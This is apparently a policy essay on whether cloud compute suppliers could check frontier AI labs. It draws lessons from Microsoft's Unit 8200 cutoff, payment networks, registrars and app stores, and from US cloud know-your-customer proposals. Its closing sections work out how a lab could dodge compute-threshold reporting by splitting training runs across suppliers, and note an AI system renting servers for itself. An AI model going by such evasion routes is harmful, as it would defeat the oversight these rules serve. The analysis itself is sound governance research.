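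Microsoft said on 4 June 2026 that the inquiry was complete and that Covington's factual findings had not changed since September. It promised stricter checks before it signs national security contracts, closer oversight of employees who hold foreign security clearances, and periodic reviews of how its policies apply when circumstances change. It had already given employees a way to anonymously report misuse of its technology. These measures should help executives learn what staff know, but they don't change the rule about customer content. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation* (2026) points out that neither Microsoft nor Covington examined what the military had stored.

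No Azure for Apartheid had demanded that Microsoft cut all ties to Israel. HG (2026) reported in *No Azure for Apartheid call out Microsoft 'sham' investigation* that the group dismissed the final update as a whitewash after a week of protests at the company's annual developer conference.

Microsoft has lost ground in Israel. Globes' *Microsoft appoints Nati Amsterdam Israel general manager* (2026) says the company's local image is at a low and more and more ministries are moving to Amazon and Google. The cutoff can't be the whole reason, because Amazon and Google had already beaten Microsoft to the government's main cloud contract, Project Nimbus, in 2021. The defence ministry reportedly wants to renew its agreement with Microsoft at the end of 2026 on a smaller scale, mostly for simpler products such as desktop software.

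The Nimbus contract makes a repeat of Microsoft's cutoff much less likely. According to a later Guardian investigation, summarised in The New Arab's *Israel uploaded 3.5m images of Palestinians to Amazon facial recognition system*, the contract stops Amazon and Google from restricting the Israeli government's or military's access on their own initiative, even if the customer breaks the terms of service. The investigation also reported that the military had uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians in early 2024 for analysis with Amazon's software. AWS replied that it had no "visibility" into what its customers run. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* notes that the leaked documents do not tie the software to any particular arrest.

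Israeli officials were already worried about losing cloud services in 2022, when the justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting service to Israel, and that the Netherlands was preparing a similar law. Nimbus addressed this by requiring data centres inside Israel, beyond the reach of foreign regulators. A frontier lab with enough bargaining power could ask its supplier for a similar promise, and because labs' contracts are mostly private, outsiders might not find out that the supplier had given up its right to refuse service.

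### If the customer were an AI lab

Suppose a lab is training a model with dangerous capabilities and has skipped the tests it promised. Its compute supplier could tell from its own records how many chips the lab was using, since when, and how much data it was storing, but not what the model could do or whether anyone had tested it. If a lab employee told a newspaper that the run had begun in March on 50,000 chips, the supplier could check the date and the number of chips, but would have to take the rest of the employee's account on trust or ask the lab.

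So the supplier would need a leak, which might come too late. Unit 8200's system began operating in 2022, about three years before the investigation exposed it, while the main stage of a training run lasts months. Leaks from a lab might come sooner, because its employees may object to its plans and can resign and speak publicly more easily than intelligence officers can. The supplier's own engineers might also notice something, but Microsoft's experience suggests that staff who work closely with a customer may sympathise with it and their head office may not ask them the right questions.

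A seven-week review would also give the lab ample time to copy a finished model elsewhere. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and Unit 8200 reportedly moved an archive 4,000 times that size within days. An unfinished training run is much harder to move because the lab would also need another large cluster of chips. A supplier would therefore do the most damage by cutting off the lab partway through the run, when outsiders have no finished model to test.

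The supplier could follow Microsoft's approach by asking the lab for its test results and cutting off access to the cluster if the lab refused. The supplier would first need a contract that required testing, whereas Microsoft could cite an existing ban on mass surveillance. Microsoft was also risking a customer that brought in only a tiny fraction of its revenue.

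## Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars

Amazon and Microsoft each cut off a customer under its own terms. Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars refuse customers far more often, and researchers have measured what some of those customers did next. Customers can replace some of these services in minutes but can barely replace others, so these cases help show how much a compute supplier's power over a lab depends on the lab's alternatives.

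### How a card network reaches a merchant

Visa and Mastercard rarely deal with merchants directly. When someone pays by card online, the merchant sends the card details to its own bank, called the acquiring bank. That bank uses the card network to ask the customer's bank for approval, and the customer's bank later sends the money.

The network's power comes from its contracts with acquiring banks. It prohibits merchants from selling certain things, and it can fine or ultimately expel a bank that serves a merchant who breaks its rules. The acquiring bank is also liable when customers dispute payments, so it commonly holds back about 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months. The merchant can lose that money if the bank closes its account.

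*Click Trajectories* (2011), by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, found that sellers who advertised through email spam relied on very few banks, though in theory they had thousands to choose from. The researchers gathered nearly a billion web addresses from spam sent between August and October 2010, visited the sites, and identified the sales organisation behind each shop selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or pirated software. They then placed orders with prepaid Visa cards, because the record of a card payment identifies the merchant's bank.

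Researchers traced the records for 76 purchases to just 13 banks. When they weighted the shops by the amount of spam advertising them, three banks handled the payments for over 95 per cent of the goods. They could not buy from every shop, so they assumed that shops belonging to the same organisation or brand used the same bank. Their purchases turned up only two exceptions.

The other services behind the shops were much easier to replace. About 900 registrars could sell a new domain name, often for less than a dollar, and thousands of companies offered hosting. Even hosts that specialised in ignoring complaints charged as little as $30 a month. By contrast, a new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange, and over the next four months Levchenko and colleagues saw only one new bank take on these sellers.

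Hosting, the service most like compute rental, was the weakest place to intervene against spam shops. The comparison with frontier labs is limited, because a lab needs a huge cluster of scarce chips, while a spam shop can run on any cheap server.

### What complaints to the banks achieved

Brand owners soon put the idea into practice. A software or drug company would buy its own product from a suspect site and report the purchase to the card network. The network would identify the acquiring bank and tell it to deal with the merchant or face fines. In June 2011, Visa also classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its penalties.

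*Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured how complaints affected sellers' merchant accounts. Over two years, the researchers tried to place 676 orders with 40 sales organisations, 25 selling medicines and 15 selling counterfeit software, and 429 orders succeeded. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints, and nearly every merchant account that drew a complaint disappeared within 30 days. They then looked at how each seller took its next payment after an account went out of use.

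| Seller's next step after an account went out of use | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Used another account at the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Moved to a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

Complaints mostly drove sellers to another bank and only occasionally out of business. Among the pharmacies, purchases stopped after 4 of the 32 accounts that drew complaints (13 per cent), compared with 18 per cent of accounts that drew none. Among the software sellers, they stopped after 6 of the 16 accounts that drew complaints (38 per cent), compared with 18 per cent of those that drew none. The samples are small, and brand owners did not choose their targets at random.

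The difference may be explained by the software campaign's one advantage, which was that a single large manufacturer pursued every seller and every new account each of them opened. A bank that took on one of these sellers could therefore expect trouble at once. One participant in a Russian-language forum wrote, "The sun is setting on the OEM era," using the trade's name for counterfeit software. The effort against pharmacies was less consistent, but a seller that survived by changing banks could still forfeit more than $1 million in withheld revenue.

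Some pharmacies adapted by demanding photo identification to keep out test buyers, which also put off real customers. A marketer for one programme said that only about a tenth of his orders went through. Two software sellers dropped the complaining company's products and kept their accounts, because no other brand owner complained. Pharmacies also disguised their sales as groceries or cosmetics. According to McCoy and colleagues, the share of pharmacy payments that were mislabelled rose from about 10 per cent in 2010 to nearly 70 per cent by the end of the study. In a later talk, McCoy (2016) described payment processors that shared blacklists of suspected test buyers.

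The card networks' power therefore depended on people who kept looking for violations, which was easy because anyone could place an order. A compute supplier can test a lab's released model in much the same way, but it couldn't find out what the lab is training from a test purchase.

### Registrars and the supply of new names

A registry keeps the master list of domain names under an ending such as .com or .cn, and registrars sell names on that list to the public. A registrar can put a name on hold, which stops browsers from using it to find the site. The site's files stay on their server, and the owner can point a new name at them.

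Liu, Levchenko and colleagues, in *On the Effects of Registrar-level Intervention* (2011), studied two attempts to use this power against spammers. In December 2009 the Chinese registry began requiring paper documents from anyone buying a .cn name. The lowest price, which had been 1 yuan during an earlier promotion, rose to 69 yuan (about $10). Spammers stopped buying .cn names almost immediately. They used up their existing stock over about six weeks and switched to Russian .ru names, and the total volume of spam did not change.

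The second attempt was more selective. In September 2010 eNom, a large American registrar, agreed to act on reports from LegitScript, a company that identifies illegal online pharmacies. The researchers had a list of 14,286 .com names that led to spam-advertised pharmacies, of which 1,223 belonged to eNom customers. eNom put 825 of these (about two-thirds) on hold. Owners moved another 151 to other registrars, and 100 of those went to the same rival within three days, apparently to avoid suspension. The owners of the suspended names suffered real losses, but eNom had sold only 9 per cent of the names on the list, so it could not act against most of the trade.

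About 1,000 companies were accredited registrars at the time. That number can overstate the choice available. *Game of Registrars* (2017) found that over 75 per cent of accredited registrars belonged to services that specialise in registering expired names the moment they become free. But even a quarter would leave hundreds of alternatives, and Liu and colleagues concluded that only a worldwide policy would make much difference.

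### Kiwi Farms and the limits of a joint effort

Kiwi Farms is a forum associated with organised harassment of individuals. In August 2022 a member falsely told Canadian police that a transgender activist had committed murders, and they sent armed officers to her home. She started a Twitter campaign to get the forum's suppliers to drop it. Vu, Hutchings and Anderson (2023) traced what happened next in *No Easy Way Out*.

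The campaign mainly targeted Cloudflare, which protected the forum against floods of junk traffic meant to knock it offline. Cloudflare defended serving the site, then dropped it on 3 September, 12 days after the campaign began. A Russian competitor dropped it two days later. A domain provider, another protection service and several of the networks that carry most of the world's internet traffic followed over the next weeks. The forum went completely offline twice, on 19–26 September and 23–29 October, and its owner restored it both times.

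The researchers had a copy of the forum's 10.1 million public posts and compared activity before and after Cloudflare's decision. Posts, active users and traffic all fell by about half. Roughly 87 per cent of casual users and half of the core members left. A rival forum saw no significant change, so a general decline in such sites probably does not explain the drop. During the outages, members moved to the forum's Telegram channels and then came back. Offline harassment was the reason for the campaign, but Vu and colleagues had no data on it.

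This coalition was much larger than any that compute suppliers have formed, and it took Kiwi Farms offline for about two weeks in all. The forum's owner had backups and the skill to rebuild, and he needed only one willing company for each service. Unlike spam sellers, the forum could operate without card payments, and its activity did not fall after Visa, Mastercard and PayPal banned it in 2016.

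### The blockade of WikiLeaks

Visa, Mastercard and PayPal stopped handling donations to WikiLeaks in December 2010, the same month Amazon stopped hosting it. WikiLeaks replaced Amazon within hours but went without card payments for much longer.

WikiLeaks took card payments through DataCell, an Icelandic company that depended on Valitor, the local agent for Visa and Mastercard. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *WikiLeaks scores big win against Visa*, WikiLeaks said its revenue fell by 95 per cent, and its founder, Julian Assange, said he had to put raising money ahead of publishing. WikiLeaks estimated its losses at more than $20 million, according to Finextra's *Icelandic court orders Valitor to process WikiLeaks donations*. It was fighting the payment companies in court at the time, so it had an interest in a high figure.

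In July 2012 a court in Reykjavik ordered Valitor to resume processing card donations to WikiLeaks. Iceland's Supreme Court agreed in April 2013 that Valitor had unlawfully ended its contract with DataCell, and ordered it to comply within 15 days or pay about $6,830 a day, according to Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013). The journalist Mia Shanley later reported that card donations had resumed. Meanwhile, supporters had avoided the blockade by giving to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, an American charity that has collected money for WikiLeaks since 2012.

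The blockade took away most of WikiLeaks' income but did not stop it from releasing the rest of its cables. The organisation put the whole collection online in September 2011, with the blockade still in force. A frontier lab is more vulnerable to a loss of funding than a small publisher because it has to keep paying for compute. But investors and business customers can pay it by bank transfer, so the card networks could disrupt its consumer subscriptions without cutting off its funding.

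### Pornhub, Steam and itch.io

Card networks have more often changed a company's behavior when it could comply and stay in business. On 4 December 2020 the New York Times published a column by Nicholas Kristof about videos of child abuse and rape on Pornhub, a pornography site that let anyone upload. Within days, Pornhub announced that it would accept uploads only from verified users. Visa and Mastercard still stopped handling its payments on 10 December, and four days later Pornhub took down all videos from unverified uploaders, roughly 10 million videos that made up most of its library.

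This looks like clear leverage over conduct, although the column had already forced one change before the networks acted. Pornhub also earned much of its money from advertising and survived without the cards. From October 2021, Mastercard required banks to make sure that every adult site they served checked the age and identity of the people in its videos, so a site could no longer avoid the rule by finding a more lenient bank.

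In July 2025 payment networks influenced two game stores, although Mastercard said it had not asked for anything. Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, published an open letter urging payment companies to stop serving Steam and itch.io over games that depicted rape and incest. Steam, the largest store for PC games, soon banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors, card networks or banks, and removed many titles. The much smaller itch.io hid all its adult games from search, including ones nobody had complained about, and said it had no time to warn their creators.

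Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that Mastercard had refused to talk to it directly. The payment processors between them had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could harm the network's brand. Both accounts can be true, because a bank that fears a fine may ban more than the network would have, leaving the merchant with no one to appeal to.

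Steam gave way despite its size because it had no good substitute for card payments and the games in question brought in very little of its revenue. A frontier lab would find it far harder to withdraw its main model and would have more reason to fight.

### App stores

Apple and Google review each app and update against published rules before release. A store can reject an update until the developer fixes a problem, or remove the app, as both companies did with Parler. In most countries, iPhone owners have no other store. European Union law has required Apple to allow rival stores since 2024, and Android users can install apps from outside Google's store, though most never do. The developer's main alternative is a website that runs in the phone's browser.

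A private threat from an app store can be enough to change a company's behaviour. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Uber, the taxi-hailing company, had secretly tagged iPhones so that it could recognise them even after their owners erased them. Two years earlier, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had summoned Uber's chief executive and threatened to remove the app unless the tagging stopped. Uber, which depended on iPhone users and could give up the tags without losing much, complied. The public did not know about the exchange at the time.

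### Civitai and Grok

Two cases involve AI companies directly. Civitai runs a site where people share models for generating images, including small add-on models that reproduce a particular person's likeness. In May 2025 its card processor decided to stop serving it because the site allowed sexual content. Civitai then banned models and images of real people, and told users that the payment companies it hoped to work with next required the ban. It was also under pressure from new laws against sexual deepfakes.

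Civitai changed its conduct, but the models stayed available elsewhere. In July, 404 Media, a technology news site, reported that users had put more than 5,000 of them on Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models. Copying a small model takes minutes, so a rule at one site did little to limit the supply. The processor had also pressured a distributor, not the labs that trained the underlying image models.

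The case of Grok, xAI's chatbot, came closer to a frontier lab. From late December 2025, users of X, the social network xAI owned, used Grok to alter photographs of women, and in some cases children, so that they appeared undressed. On 9 January 2026, three Democratic senators asked Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their app stores until the company fixed the problem. A coalition of advocacy groups made the same demand the following week.

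Neither store removed either app during those weeks. X restricted image generation to paying users on 9 January. Indonesia and Malaysia then blocked Grok, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation. On 14 January, X said that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Governments had therefore given xAI strong reasons to act even if the stores did not remove the apps. Apple or Google may have warned the company privately, as Apple did with Uber, so their leaving the apps up does not prove that they did nothing.

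Removing them would have been awkward, particularly for Apple. X and xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, alleging that it favoured a competing chatbot, OpenAI's ChatGPT, and removing Grok would have given them a new grievance. Grok would also have remained available on its own website. An app store can reduce a model's audience, but it does not control the data centres where the model runs.

### Who holds the gatekeepers to account

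Many people object to this kind of power because the companies that use it are not accountable to anyone for the result. The Freedom of the Press Foundation maintains that US officials pressed companies to cut off WikiLeaks although no court had found that WikiLeaks broke the law. Reporters Without Borders called the blocking of payments arbitrary in a statement carried by the digital rights network EDRi. Valitor, formerly Visa Iceland, was among the banks that Levchenko and colleagues traced, and had handled payment for a herbal supplement advertised through spam.

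Officials can also use a gatekeeper to get what they could not get through a law. *Internet Payment Blockades* (Bridy 2015) gives the campaign against counterfeit goods as an example. Brand and copyright owners had failed to persuade legislators or judges to make card networks police their merchants, and the executive branch then secured the networks' cooperation in a voluntary agreement. In 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County in Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to drop Backpage, a site that carried adult advertisements, and both did so within days. A federal appeals court later ruled that his letters were an unconstitutional threat. Campaigners who hold no office can do something similar, as the Steam and itch.io cases show.

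Vu and colleagues give the usual reply that a company that stops serving a customer who breaks its terms is using its contractual rights, and the customer remains free to speak elsewhere. Waiting for the courts can also be dangerous. Cloudflare said it had contacted police in several countries about Kiwi Farms and acted alone because the threats were growing faster than the legal process could move. Vu and colleagues estimate that if a regulator needed a court's approval for each step, the gap between steps would grow from hours to months.

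Switching providers works well for customers of registrars, who can find another within hours. It works much less well when a gatekeeper has few rivals, and those gatekeepers also have the most power. In 2023, the Greek company Harica, one of only two authorities that issued certificates for sites on the dark web, announced that it would revoke those of Kiwi Farms. It postponed the decision after someone pointed out how few alternatives the forum had. Contracts can also protect customers, but DataCell needed more than two years to enforce its rights against Valitor.

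A compute supplier that could stop a lab would raise the same problem. An official who disliked the lab's politics, or a commercial rival, could try to use the supplier the way the sheriff used Visa. Published rules, notice and an independent appeal would reduce that danger but also slow the supplier down.

### Which of these features compute suppliers share

Kraakman's requirement that a gatekeeper be effective even when its target can turn to other providers explains much of the difference between banks and registrars. The target's size also matters, as does whether competing gatekeepers must follow the same rules.

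| Gatekeeper | Target's alternatives | Usual size of the target | Rules binding competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card networks | Two main networks, and few banks that accept risky sellers | Tiny beside the network | Each network's rules bind all its member banks |
| App stores | A website, or other stores on some phones | Mostly small, with a few giants | None, though Apple's and Google's rules are similar |
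| Domain registrars | Hundreds of other registrars | Tiny | Basic accreditation terms, with little agreement on abuse |
| Compute suppliers | The few companies with enough chips | Large | None on how a lab trains or tests its models |

Compute suppliers partly share the first feature. A lab that loses its supplier cannot quickly replace a large cluster, and in a shortage it might wait longer than a spam seller waits for a new bank.

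Payment networks, app stores and domain registrars do not depend heavily on any one customer. Losing Pornhub's fees made little difference to Visa, and no registrar relies on a single spammer for its business. A frontier lab, however, is among the largest customers a compute supplier can have.

The lack of a common rulebook for compute suppliers may matter more. When a bank closes a seller's account after a complaint, the card network can threaten to fine the next bank that opens one for that seller, and the software campaign succeeded because somebody kept enforcing that threat. No organisation can fine Oracle for taking on a lab that Microsoft has refused. The big suppliers could face an antitrust claim if they agreed to refuse a lab, so a common rule would probably have to come from a government.

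## Customer-identification rules for cloud providers in the United States

The US government came closest to a common rule for compute suppliers in January 2024, when the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training large AI models. The rule would not have applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, which are American companies. Other proposals from the same period would have covered them, but none became law.

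### How a rule about hackers came to cover AI

Foreign hackers often rent American servers to attack American targets, and may have moved to other servers by the time investigators trace an attack. On the last full day of his first term, President Trump signed *Executive Order 13984* (2021), which directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify their foreign customers' identities, as banks do under know-your-customer (KYC) rules. These providers rent out processing power, storage and networks on which customers run their own software.

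The order relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict dealings with foreign people and countries during a declared emergency. The act was suited to targeting foreign hackers, but it gave the government little basis for regulating dealings between American suppliers and American customers.

Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. It had still not published a proposal when President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. Under the order, suppliers would also have to report foreign customers who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, Heim and Egan (2023) explained that the initial definition covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). They supported this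 threshold because it left out existing models but would cover the next generation.

Under the order, suppliers would report on foreign developers, but American labs had to report to the government themselves. Their reports had to include the results of tests in which experts tried to get dangerous behaviour out of their models.

### What the 2024 proposal required

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, set out the details in a draft rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The rule would have applied to every American company that rents out computing infrastructure, including those that resell another provider's service, but not to American providers' foreign subsidiaries. The bureau counted about 25 main providers. Its upper estimate was 1,837 businesses, but that included every American telecommunications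 reseller, most of which probably don't sell cloud services.

Before opening an account for a foreign customer, a provider would have had to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which it would use the service
- the means and source of payment
- an email address and telephone number
- the internet addresses from which the customer logged in
- for a company, the names of its beneficial owners, meaning any individual who exercises substantial control over it or owns at least 25 per cent of it.

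Providers could check these details with documents or by other methods, as long as they formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. They would keep the records for two years after the account closed and certify their procedures to Commerce every year.

Providers would have had to ask every customer for basic information to tell foreign customers from American ones. Once a provider had established that a customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rest of the rule would not have applied to that account. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably have been exempt from the rest of the rule for this reason, unless a foreign individual had "substantial control" of the company. The bureau was still asking the public what that phrase should mean.

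A separate part of the draft would have required suppliers to report, within 15 days, any deal that could lead to a foreign customer training a large AI model with potential uses in cyberattacks. The 15 days would have run from the deal or from when the supplier learned that the training would qualify, and a supplier that deliberately ignored the signs would have counted as knowing. The report had to identify the customer and give the estimated number of operations, the start and finish dates, and the type of chip. It also had to describe how the customer protected its trained model from theft, and any breach in the past four years that had exposed a model or its source code. The bureau planned to publish the size threshold separately and update it as the technology changed.

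In one of the bureau's examples, which resembles the deals large cloud companies have made with AI labs, an American company invests in a foreign lab and provides part of the money as credits for its own servers. The company must report the deal if it has reason to believe the lab will use the credits to train a qualifying model. It would not have to report the same investment in an American-owned lab in San Francisco.

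Commerce could also have banned or restricted accounts held by foreign persons who repeatedly used American servers for cyberattacks, or accounts from countries where many such customers operated. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, which is long enough to train a large model. Alan Estevez, who headed the Bureau of Industry and Security, presented the draft in the bureau's announcement as a warning to foreign hackers, and these powers fit that description. They would not have let Commerce stop a customer for testing a model badly.

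A provider that broke the rule would have faced a civil penalty of up to $250,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. For a training run costing $50 million, the maximum would have been $100 million. A wilful violation could have brought a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison. These penalties would have applied to providers that failed to check customers' identities or report AI training, regardless of what the customer's model did. A provider could have avoided the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse of its servers, but it would still have had to report AI training.

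### Where the rule and the Remote Access Security Act stand

Commerce did not finish the rule before Biden left office. On 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had instructed Commerce to require the AI reports. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce could still have completed the identity-check requirements, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by October 2026.

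Congress has also been working on a gap in US export controls, which restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China but do not clearly prevent Chinese companies from renting the same chips over the internet. According to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department does not consider cloud services to be exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department require licences for remote access to controlled technology and penalise violations.

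The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. Senators McCormick, a Republican, and Wyden, a Democrat, had introduced a Senate version the month before, according to *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025), an announcement from McCormick's office. After the House vote, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported that the bill was waiting for the Senate Banking Committee. The advocacy group FDD Action endorsed the bill on 25 June in *H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act* (2026), and the bill does not appear to have become law since. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, supports the bill but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate text defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

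If the act passes and Commerce uses the new power, suppliers will need to know more about their foreign customers to avoid serving a prohibited one. An American lab renting chips in Texas for its own staff would see little change.

### Proposals that would have covered American labs

Unlike Commerce's draft, Egan and Heim's scheme would apply only to customers using enough compute to train a frontier model, whatever their nationality. Egan and Heim suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount of compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then the leading models of OpenAI and Anthropic, and reviewing it regularly. They gave no number, but outside estimates put GPT-4's training at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about a fifth of the threshold in Biden's order.

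Above the threshold, a supplier would identify the company, its directors and its owners, and ask for a general description of the work. It would then watch for changes, such as when a customer that had planned to run existing models appeared to be training a new one. It would also report customers that matched high-risk profiles set by the government. Most of the suggested profiles involve foreign ties or unexplained funding, but one would cover any customer that asked for much more compute than developers typically use for the most advanced models. That could include an American lab planning an unusually large run. Egan and Heim also wanted suppliers to confirm that each customer was a real legal entity, in case an AI system tried to rent servers for itself.

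The scheme could support rules on a lab's conduct. If the government made the labs' voluntary safety commitments mandatory, a supplier could ask a customer to confirm that it was following them before giving it access. Regulators could order the supplier to pause or end service to a customer that violated the scheme. The government would then have leverage over the lab's conduct, and the supplier would only be carrying out an order.

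Egan and Heim recommended substantial fines for deliberate violations and suggested rewards for whistleblowers because the history of bank regulation made them wary of unenforced rules. US regulators did not enforce the reporting requirements of the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985.

Microsoft's policy paper *Governing AI*, published in May 2023, extended the "know your customer" idea from banking into "KY3C", which meant knowing your cloud, your customer and your content. Developers of powerful models would have to know which cloud their models ran on. For sensitive uses, the company dealing directly with a customer would verify the customer's identity. AI-generated content would carry labels so that the public could recognise it. Microsoft also proposed licences for the most capable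 models and the data centres that ran them, without setting a numerical threshold. Its partner OpenAI would have needed such a licence. But licensing would also have suited Microsoft, which already had large, secure data centres and could easily afford to comply, so the proposal is weak evidence that it wanted to restrain the labs it served.

California came closest to enacting duties of this kind when its legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill defined a computing cluster as a set of machines, joined by fast data-centre networking, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. A covered model was mainly one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost over $100 million to train. Whenever a customer used enough compute to train such a model, the cluster's operator would have had to identify the customer, ask about its business purpose, assess whether it intended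 to train a covered model, and keep records for the state's attorney general. The operator would also have had to be able to promptly shut down everything the customer was using to train or run models.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone was using them in risky settings. The state's later frontier AI law, SB 53 (2025), puts duties on developers but not on cluster operators.

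SB 1047 would also have required developers to be able to shut down their own models. If a lab rented its compute, its supplier could have shut them down too, whereas only the lab could have done so if it owned its data centre.

| Proposal | Would it cover American labs? | Size that triggers it | Outcome by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce's draft rule (2024) | No | None for identity checks; AI threshold to follow | Apparently never finalised |
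| Remote Access Security Act (2026) | No, it concerns foreign access | None; it depends on which technology is controlled | Passed by the House only |
| Egan and Heim (2023) | Yes | Compute used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2 | Not adopted |
| Microsoft (2023) | Yes | No number given | Not adopted |
| SB 1047 (2024) | Yes | Cluster of 10²⁰ operations a second; model of 10²⁶ operations costing over $100 million | Vetoed |

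### What a supplier can observe

A supplier's billing records show how many chips a customer uses, what type they are, and for how many hours they are used. The supplier also knows how it has connected the chips, since customers training large models usually ask for one tightly linked cluster. Egan and Heim point out that customers have to negotiate for very large orders, so the supplier should know about them before training begins.

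A supplier could also measure electricity use and network traffic, which would often show whether chips were training a model or answering users' questions. Thousands of chips training one model work in step and constantly exchange results, so their power use tends to stay high for weeks and to rise and fall together. Chips answering users' questions work more independently, and their load varies with the time of day. However, Egan and Heim treated this as a subject for research, and a lab could make the patterns harder to read by mixing the two kinds of work.

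None of this normally shows the supplier the training data, the code, the model or its test results, just as Microsoft's business records did not show what Unit 8200 had stored. Some suppliers also offer "confidential computing", which uses encryption to make it technically impossible for them to look. This would have been a problem for Commerce's draft, because a supplier can't tell from its own records how well a customer protects a trained model. The supplier would have had to ask the customer and pass on an answer it might not be able to verify. Egan and Heim mention techniques that might let customers prove what they had used their compute for without revealing the model, but these were at an early stage.

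### When 100,000 chips cross the threshold

Suppose a lab rents 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. At full speed they could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, which is exactly the size of cluster that SB 1047 would have covered. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. If 40 per cent of their capacity goes into useful work, the calculation is:

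100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

The bill for those 29 days would show about 69 million chip-hours, but not that the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed, which depends on how well the lab's software runs. A supplier that assumed full speed would calculate that the lab had crossed the threshold in under 12 days, while at 30 per cent the lab would need almost 39 days. The regulator would therefore need to set a standard assumption to make suppliers' reports comparable.

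Egan and Heim recommend warnings when a customer reaches points such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. In this example, the customer would reach those points on about day 15 and day 23. Under Commerce's 15-day deadline, a supplier that first realised on day 15 that a foreign customer was training such a model could have waited until day 30 to report it, a day after the run crossed the threshold.

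A customer's total usage also overstates the size of its largest model. Egan and Heim note that a project can use two to four times as much compute as the training itself, because developers run experiments and refine their models. A customer that had used 10²⁶ operations might therefore have put only a quarter to a half of them into the finished model.

The problem is worse with big labs because they use much of their compute to serve customers. At the same speed, a lab with 500,000 chips would get through 10²⁶ operations in about six days, even if it used every chip to answer questions. Its supplier would therefore learn almost nothing from seeing it cross a cumulative threshold. To report anything useful, the supplier would have to pick out individual training runs using the less reliable clues from power and network traffic.

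### Objections to identification rules

Companies that commented on Commerce's plans in 2021 expected substantial costs. Commerce estimated the cost across all businesses at between about $271,000 and $171.7 million a year; the high figure depends on counting telecommunications resellers. It also estimated that verifying a customer or reporting a training run would take about 20 minutes on average. By comparison, American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022 on complying with rules against financial crime. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme would apply to only a handful of models and to suppliers that could easily afford it. Their argument is persuasive for a rule with a high threshold, but it doesn't apply to Commerce's draft, which covered foreign customers of any size.

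The same difference matters for privacy. The law firm Wiley warned in *A Final Trump EO Would Regulate Cloud, Software and Remote Computing Services* (2021) that the first order could expand the government's ability to monitor internet users. Commerce's draft would have required providers to collect information from ordinary customers, including Americans, just to find out which ones were foreign. Egan and Heim's scheme would rely on billing records that providers already have and corporate details that customers already give their banks. A company renting tens of thousands of chips also has a weaker claim to anonymity than someone renting one server for a website.

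Foreign customers could move to suppliers in other countries, a risk that commenters raised in 2021 and that Egan and Heim acknowledge. They recommend agreeing on common standards with allies, and suggest that the United States could ultimately withhold chips from countries that refuse. In 2023 American companies owned most of the world's data centres large enough for a big training run, so leaving American providers was difficult. That advantage may not last, and a strict American rule would give other countries a reason to build more data centres. Under Commerce's draft, a customer could also have tried to avoid the rule by signing with an American provider's foreign subsidiary.

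Customers could also keep renting in the United States and hide who they were. Some commenters thought skilled hackers would defeat the identity checks, and a company can conceal its real owners behind a shell company. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal register of company owners would help, but the Treasury exempted American companies from it in March 2025.

A lab could also avoid detection by splitting the work among suppliers. If the lab in the example rented 25,000 chips from each of four suppliers, each supplier would count only 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, too few to trigger even the 50 per cent warning. Bank customers use a similar tactic, now a crime, when they split a large cash deposit to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit.

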